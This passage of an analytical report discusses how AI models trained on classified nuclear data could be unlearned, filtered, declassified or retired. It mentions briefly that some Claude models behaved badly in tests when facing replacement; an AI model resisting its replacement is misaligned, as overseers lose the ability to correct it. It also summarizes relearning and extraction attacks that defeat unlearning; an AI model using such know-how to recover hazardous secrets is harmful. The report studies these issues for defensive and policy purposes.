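A larger α destroys more of the old model, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then restores the wanted abilities. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing.

On a more realistic test, which used questions related to weapons of mass destruction and Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, the method lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by 4.88% and was no longer clearly better than competing methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

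These experiments measured how fast someone can teach a model a subject again, using text about that subject. A thief trying to get the number of steps at Corrin Point from the model would not have such text, because anyone who had it would not need the model. Deeb and Roger's test is closer to that situation because the attacker lacks the facts they are trying to recover. Lee and colleagues' method might well do better than ordinary unlearning on that test, but they used it to remove whole subjects and did not test it on single facts that exist nowhere else.

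### Results from 2026

Research published in 2026 has not made unlearning reliable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can restore what a model has supposedly forgotten, and that researchers understand little about why. It proposes a more robust method that takes into account minor components of the model's internal representations. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds current techniques fragile.

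A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an attack that restored a model's score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The attack altered the model's calculations without changing its weights. The survey also covers a newer defense, in which engineers look for the small change to the weights that would best revive the knowledge and train the model to withstand it. This helps against changes of the size they prepared for, but Lee and colleagues found that one such method weakened considerably under longer retraining.

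The goal of some older work on "exact" unlearning is to produce the same weights as retraining without the data. Lee and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models. No method appears to guarantee that a particular fact has been removed from such a model's weights.

### Knowledge in removable weights

Engineers can instead decide before training which weights will learn from the classified data. Gradient routing, a method Alex Cloud and others described in 2024, controls which weights each piece of training text can change. A laboratory could mark its classified reports, let them change only a reserved group of weights, and delete that group later. The other weights would learn from the rest of the training text.

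The idea is attractive because the model could learn classified and unclassified material in the same training run. But it depends on correct marking, and old reports often lack markings on individual paragraphs. An unmarked secret would go into the ordinary weights, so deleting the reserved group would not remove it.

Classified information could also reach the other weights indirectly. While the model trains on unclassified text, the reserved weights may still take part in its calculations, so the updates to the other weights can depend on what the reserved ones contain. The effect may be tiny, but an official would need evidence that it is. An adapter trained last, on a base model that stays fixed, does not have this problem.

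### Filtering the data before training

The strongest evidence for keeping knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted openly released models to lack knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, using all the text for some and a filtered version for others.

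The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The stricter version removed every flagged document, while the milder one used a small language model to check some of them and restore the harmless ones. That model was trained on about 198,000 examples, some of them labeled by experts. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

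The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and far worse on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that they scored near chance on questions without multiple-choice options. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas earlier defenses, applied after training, had typically failed within several hundred steps. Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

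A filtered model could still use the hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an attack that combined retraining with supplying documents defeated all of the defenses. These limits are a serious problem for biology, where the literature is public, but they matter less for a nuclear secret, because someone who can put the secret in the prompt already has it.

A weapons archive would also be harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues could throw out 8% of the internet's documents to be safe, but a list of suspicious words would flag nearly everything at Los Alamos. Because the list could not separate an unclassified description of plutonium from a secret measurement, the laboratory would need people who know the classification guides to check the text.

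At least they would have text to check. Sandia's first set of documents for Chandler came to about 300,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a review would take

300,000 × 2 = 600,000 minutes

or 10,000 hours, about five working years for one person. A team of ten could do it in six months. If none of those pages contains the secret, and neither does anything else that affected the training, the weights cannot depend on it. The model might still guess the secret or work it out, but it could not have memorized it. Nobody has to understand the weights to reach that conclusion, which is why it is easier to show that a model never learned something than that it has forgotten it.

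### Why a failed search proves little

With unlearning, an official would mostly have to rely on questioning the model. Suppose testers ask 10,000 questions and the model reveals no secrets. If the questions were a random sample of what users might ask, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate of disclosure was below about

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

The test result is consistent with a user getting up to 300 secrets by asking a million similar questions. Attackers also change the wording, retrain the model and examine its calculations rather than asking questions at random. If the file were released, they would still have it when somebody invented a better method.

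Testers would have an advantage over attackers, who may not recognize a correct answer. Testers know the secrets, so they can check directly whether the model gives the right number an unusually high probability. They could also plant invented facts in the archive before training, such as a fictional lighthouse with a randomly chosen number of steps, then check after unlearning whether the model still gives that number a higher probability than others that could have been chosen. A few hundred such facts would give a useful measure of how well the method works.

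This would still be evidence only about the planted facts. A real secret might appear in forty reports, be connected to many other facts, or follow from two facts the model has kept. Nobody can test for a secret they have forgotten is in the archive, and the forget set would omit it too.

### Would a negligible risk be enough?

The government doesn't require proof that a paper document contains no secrets before declassifying it. Reviewers get tired and miss things, and the *Progressive* case showed that the government had declassified weapons reports by mistake. It may seem odd to hold a model to a higher standard if it is less likely to reveal a secret than a reviewer is to overlook one.

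Deeb and Roger acknowledge a version of this point, writing that removing information is "stronger than strictly required" because safety may need only that the information be hard enough to get. The law also leaves some room for risk. A table published by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the 1946 Act allowed publication of data only "without adversely affecting" the common defense and security. The 1954 version changed this to "without undue risk", which is arguably more lenient.

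But under section 142, the number of steps remains Restricted Data if publishing it would be an undue risk, however hard it is to extract from a model. The status of the weights file depends on whether it "contains or reveals" the number. If the department set a threshold for that, it might treat weights as unclassified when they give each known secret at most twice the probability that a clean reference model does. By Morris and colleagues' measure, that would allow at most one bit of memorization per secret in the wording tested.

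A threshold like this would make most sense inside the government. A laboratory could use it to decide whether a model may move from a Top Secret network to a Secret one, where users still have clearances and officials can recall the weights if someone finds a new attack. Public release is permanent and gives every attacker unlimited attempts. A newly discovered extraction technique might also work on every secret in the weights, whereas a reviewer's mistake exposes one page.

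### Four routes to an unclassified model

A laboratory could try to remove the secrets by unlearning, delete a classified adapter, retrain from clean data, or wait for the government to declassify the underlying facts.

| Route | What the laboratory would have afterwards | Evidence a classification officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The trained model, perhaps slightly damaged | That no known or future method can recover any remaining secret |
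| Deleting an adapter | The base model as it was before classified training | Matching file fingerprints and a record that nobody merged the adapter |
| Retraining from clean data | A new model with only unclassified knowledge | A review of all the training text and a record of what went into training |
| Waiting | The original trained model, by then very old | A guide entry declassifying every secret in the training data |

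Unlearning looks like the weakest route to declassification, although it is the only one that could preserve most of what the model learned without a long wait. Evidence that it worked would be the hardest to supply. It also requires a forget set, which would collect the laboratory's secrets in one place and need strong protection. An officer could reasonably use unlearning as an extra precaution for a model that stays classified, but current experiments do not justify releasing a model because it has undergone unlearning.

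Deleting an adapter gives much better evidence. If the base model's fingerprint matches the developer's copy, its weights contain nothing from the archive. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, the laboratory should get a fresh copy from the developer rather than subtract the adapter, because rounding errors could still depend on the adapter's secret weights. The drawback is that the laboratory gets back only the original model.

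A developer could keep more of what the model learned by training two adapters, one on unclassified reports and the other on classified ones, and later deleting only the second. Engineers should train the unclassified adapter first, or separately, because if the classified adapter is attached during that training, the unclassified adapter's weights will partly compensate for the secrets in the classified one.

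Retraining from clean data is the most promising way to get an unclassified model that is better than the base model. It costs less than training from scratch, because the laboratory can go back to the base model and train it on reviewed documents. Chandler's published training runs each took less than two days, so reviewing the documents would take far longer than the computing. Unlearning makes most sense when retraining is too expensive, so there is much less reason to use it here.

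Even if every document is clean, the officer would still have to consider whether the unclassified facts reveal a secret in combination. This is a familiar question about collections of documents, and the officer can ask it before anyone trains a model. The department's own reviewers would have to approve the result before a public release.

Waiting for the training data to be declassified needs no new technique, but the weights would have to stay classified until the last secret in the data was declassified. Nobody can be sure which facts the model memorized, so the officer would have to assume that it might contain any of them. Some could be military information that needs the Defense Department's agreement to declassify, and others could be detailed weapon designs, which may stay secret indefinitely. A leak would help only if it were authoritative enough for the department to consider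 declassifying the information.

A model trained on a broad weapons archive might therefore not be declassified for many decades, by which time it would be of more historical than technical interest. A model trained only on a subject that officials expect to declassify soon might be worth keeping. For most others, the laboratory would have to decide whether to keep guarding an obsolete model or destroy it.

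## Retiring a classified model, with the removal of Claude as the test case

No public source describes anyone retiring a model trained on classified data. The closest comparable case is the US government's removal of Anthropic's Claude models from its systems in 2026. Agencies had deployed these as commercial models, and no public evidence suggests they were trained on nuclear secrets. The removal therefore provides good evidence of how hard it is to replace a model, but very little about how to dispose of one.

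### The order to stop using Claude

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products within six months, according to Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

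The formal determination followed on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which meant by September 2.

Trump's order also covered the Energy Department. Claude was available to staff across Lawrence Livermore (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*), probably for unclassified work. NNSA had also helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." The department does not appear to have published the result.

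Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the government had relied on two different laws. The California judge issued a preliminary injunction in March and struck down one designation on August 27 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist anyway (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The other designation was still in force, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

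On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

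The September ruling also bears on nuclear models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. That fear makes most sense for a model the vendor keeps updating. A laboratory that holds the weights can check their fingerprint to detect any later change, but this check would not detect anything the vendor built in before delivery.

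### Six months to change vendors

*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude in operations against Iran after Trump's order. The phase-out period allowed this, but the use of Claude suggests that commanders had no substitute ready. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

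On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180-day limit had run out eight days earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that Maven, the military's system from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. No public report appears to confirm that the remaining 10% moved on time.

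Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better, though he had an interest in saying so. Another official told the same reporter anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the government systems' lack of features such as AI agents and a link to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

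Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it. The Pentagon's remedy is to use several.

That remedy takes little work for models that only read documents, since staff mostly have to reconnect software and check that their old prompts still work. It takes much more for a model trained on classified nuclear data, because a laboratory that wanted a spare would have to train a second company's model on the same data and then guard two sets of classified weights. This is a fairly strong argument for using retrieval wherever it is good enough.

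Claude's removal did not test how to dispose of a classified model. Nobody appears to have said publicly what happened to the Claude weights on classified computers, and if those weights were never trained on classified data, what happened to them may not have mattered much.

### Finding and destroying every copy

A laboratory that decides to destroy a nuclear-trained model first has to find it, and training leaves many more files than the finished one. Long training runs sometimes crash, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume. A checkpoint is usually much larger than the model. For each weight it may hold a 2-byte working value, a more precise 4-byte value, and two 4-byte running averages that help the software decide how far to move the weight next. For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to

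70 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 980 billion bytes

or 980 gigabytes, against 140 for the finished weights alone. Twenty checkpoints would fill 19.6 terabytes. Every one made after training began may contain secrets, and the running averages carry traces of the passages the model trained on most recently.

The number of copies grows once the model is in use. Each server loads a copy into memory, the backup system may copy the disk overnight, and engineers may compress the weights to fit a smaller machine. Someone may also have merged an adapter into the weights and saved the result under a new name.

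Searching for the file's hash would miss any copy that someone had compressed, merged or split into several files. It would be better to compare the weights, because a compressed weight matrix, treated as a vector, still points in almost the same direction as the original. That search would also flag copies of the base model that had no classified training, and a person would have to separate those out. Logging each copy when someone makes it would be easier. A laboratory that starts logging only at retirement will have to guess what copies already exist.

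Deleting a file normally just marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives make overwriting unreliable because they spread new data across different memory cells to even out wear. The government therefore destroys classified drives physically. The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual*, which other agencies commonly follow, calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles about 2 millimeters across or burning them. Staff may instead wipe a magnetic hard drive with a strong magnetic field and then bend or break the platters. Ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

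These rules suit a drive that holds one model, but a supercomputer spreads each file over hundreds or thousands of drives that it shares with other projects. To remove one model from a machine like Venado, a laboratory would probably delete the files, keep the machine classified, and destroy the drives years later when they wear out, rather than grind them all up immediately. If engineers had encrypted the model under its own key from the start, they could also destroy the key, leaving any fragments unreadable unless somebody had kept a copy of the key. Standards for less sensitive data accept this as a form of erasure, but for Restricted Data it looks more like a sensible extra step.

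None of this affects a copy that has already been taken, and the Swiss government's destruction of the Tinner files probably didn't affect any copies taken earlier either. Destroying every known copy can also make a theft harder to investigate. If a foreign weapons program later seemed to know something from the archive, officials would want to query the old model to find out whether it could have been the source.

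### Reasons to keep an old model

The law may require a laboratory to keep at least some of the files. Federal law defines records as recorded information, "regardless of form or characteristics", that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth keeping as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains. This definition could easily cover model weights. An agency may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, and destroying them willfully and unlawfully is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. These rules also apply to the laboratories' contractors, because their contracts make most of the records they create government property.

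The Archivist's general schedules let agencies discard intermediate files once the final version exists and nobody needs the earlier ones. Most checkpoints would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether the finished weights would, particularly if somebody relied on them for a decision.

The laboratories make such decisions every year, when their directors must report on whether the weapons in the stockpile are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. There is no public record of a language model contributing to one of these assessments. If one did, and reviewers discovered in 2035 that it had confused two alloys, they would want to know which earlier assessments the mistake had affected.

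Saved prompts and answers would settle part of that, because they show exactly what answers the engineers received. Running the old model again may not reproduce those answers. Computers round after each addition, so a newer machine that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different total. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which word the model produces, and everything after it. But a reviewer needs the weights to ask questions that nobody asked at the time, such as whether the model would have made the same mistake about a third alloy.

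The nuclear complex has lost knowledge that it later needed. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When NNSA needed more to refurbish the warheads, it no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and delayed the refurbishment.

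Fogbank is a better argument for keeping records than for keeping a model trained on them. According to a 2009 account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the new material failed at first because modern purification removed an impurity that the old process had left in. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they did not write it down, and a model trained on their reports would have lacked that information too. Engineers' prompts might preserve more of this kind of knowledge than the model's weights do. An engineer asking a chatbot for help may mention that a batch came out better on humid days, a detail that would probably not appear in a formal report.

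If the laboratory keeps the weights, it may also have to guard them long after anybody wants to use them, because they may never be declassified. Most obsolete software does not need this protection. An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive in a vault is at least much less exposed to attack than a running model. For the copy to be usable in 2060, somebody must also have stored a plain description of how to multiply the weights, along with some test questions and the answers the model should give.

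### When the vendor stops supporting the base model

A model can also become obsolete because its developer stops supporting it. AI companies regularly withdraw old models from their online services, often within a year or two of releasing something better. A laboratory that holds the weights can keep running them, as Los Alamos could with o3 if its license allows. But the company may stop fixing security flaws in the software that runs the model or adapting that software to new processors, and fewer of its staff will remember how the model behaves. The laboratory's engineers will also see how far their model has fallen behind when they use newer ones at home.

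The classified training cannot be moved directly to a newer base model, because an adapter or a set of weight changes fits only the model it was made for. If the new model's weight matrices are a different size, the changes cannot even be added to them.

So the laboratory has to train the new model on the archive again. The computing may be easier than the staff's work. They would have to reassemble the documents, check whether each program still permits their use, test the new model and guard a new set of checkpoints. If the laboratory changed its base model every three years, a 30-year warhead program would go through ten generations of classified weights. NNSA's Hammond spoke of a capability to "consistently retrain" models, so the agency seems to expect repeated retraining.

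Retraining offers a chance to leave out reports that proved wrong or should never have been in the collection. Training the new model on the old one's answers would be quicker and avoid reopening the archive, but it would pass on the old model's errors and some of its secrets.

An openly released base model makes a laboratory less dependent on a vendor, because nobody can take back a copy the laboratory already has. The laboratory still has to retrain, since open models become obsolete just as quickly.

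### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value older models, that researchers can learn from them, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic added, more speculatively, that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed.

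If a laboratory had trained a Claude model on nuclear secrets, destroying the trained version would probably not break this promise. That version would never have been publicly released, and "internal use" most naturally means use inside Anthropic. Anthropic could keep its own copy of the original weights while the laboratory ground up its drives. The case is less clear for versions that Anthropic itself makes for national security customers, because they are neither public nor, in the ordinary sense, internal.

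The reasons for the promise apply more broadly than its wording. If a model's possible preferences deserve some consideration, training it on warhead reports would not obviously change that, and keeping the original model would not preserve the changes made by training. Anthropic could not legally store the altered weights. It could ask in the license that the laboratory keep a copy, but NNSA has not promised to do so and might reasonably refuse. The retirement interview would also be awkward, because a cleared official would have to conduct it and the transcript might be classified.

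The government could decide that a commercial model had derived a nuclear secret from public sources and order the company to surrender or destroy every copy. That order would directly conflict with a voluntary commitment to preserve the model, and the commitment would not excuse the company from a lawful order. Officials could avoid the conflict by allowing one copy to remain in an approved vault.

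The promise may help a laboratory that archives an adapter and later needs the base model to run it. But the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and a warhead may outlast the company, so the laboratory would be wise to store its own copy of the base model with the adapter.

### An inventory for one hypothetical model

Breakwater is a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights. Los Alamos licensed the base model from a company, trained all its weights on Secret/Restricted Data reports, added an adapter for one warhead program, and gave a copy to Livermore. After four years, both laboratories want to replace it. The lawyers have decided that the finished weights are a record.

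| Item | Holder | Size | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base weights | The company | 140 GB | None; the company keeps its own file |
| Base weights as delivered | Los Alamos vault | 140 GB | Keep for comparison, if the license allows |
| 20 training checkpoints | Los Alamos supercomputer | 19.6 TB | Delete once the finished weights pass their tests; destroy the drives when they leave service |
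| Finished weights in use | Los Alamos servers | 140 GB | Delete at shutdown, then treat the drives the same way |
| Finished weights in use | Livermore servers | 140 GB | The same, with written confirmation to Los Alamos |
| Compressed weights | A production plant | 35 GB | Destroy the drive |
| Adapter | The warhead program | 40 MB | Move one copy to the vault and destroy the others |
| Backups | Tapes at both laboratories | Unknown | Destroy when no other project needs the tapes |
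| Search index | Both laboratories | Varies | Keep for the next model, or delete with the documents' consent forms |
| Prompts and answers | Both laboratories | Varies | Keep as records |
| Archive copies of the finished weights | Vaults at both laboratories | 280 GB | Keep encrypted and offline; review every five years |
| List of training documents and settings | Los Alamos vault | Small | Keep as long as the archive copies |

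Not counting the backups and the adapter, 25 files hold weights trained on the classified data: 20 checkpoints, two working copies, the compressed copy and two archive copies. Only the archive copies remain after retirement. Los Alamos should make them and check that they run before anyone deletes anything else at retirement. It should delete the checkpoints years earlier, when training ends, because nobody needs them by then and they are by far the largest part of what a thief could take.

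The laboratory is most likely to miss the compressed copy, because an engineer at the plant may have made it in an afternoon and its fingerprint matches nothing on the list. The tapes would probably take longest to clear, because they also hold other programs' files, some with their own retention periods. Breakwater's weights could remain in a tape library for years after both laboratories had recorded the model as retired.
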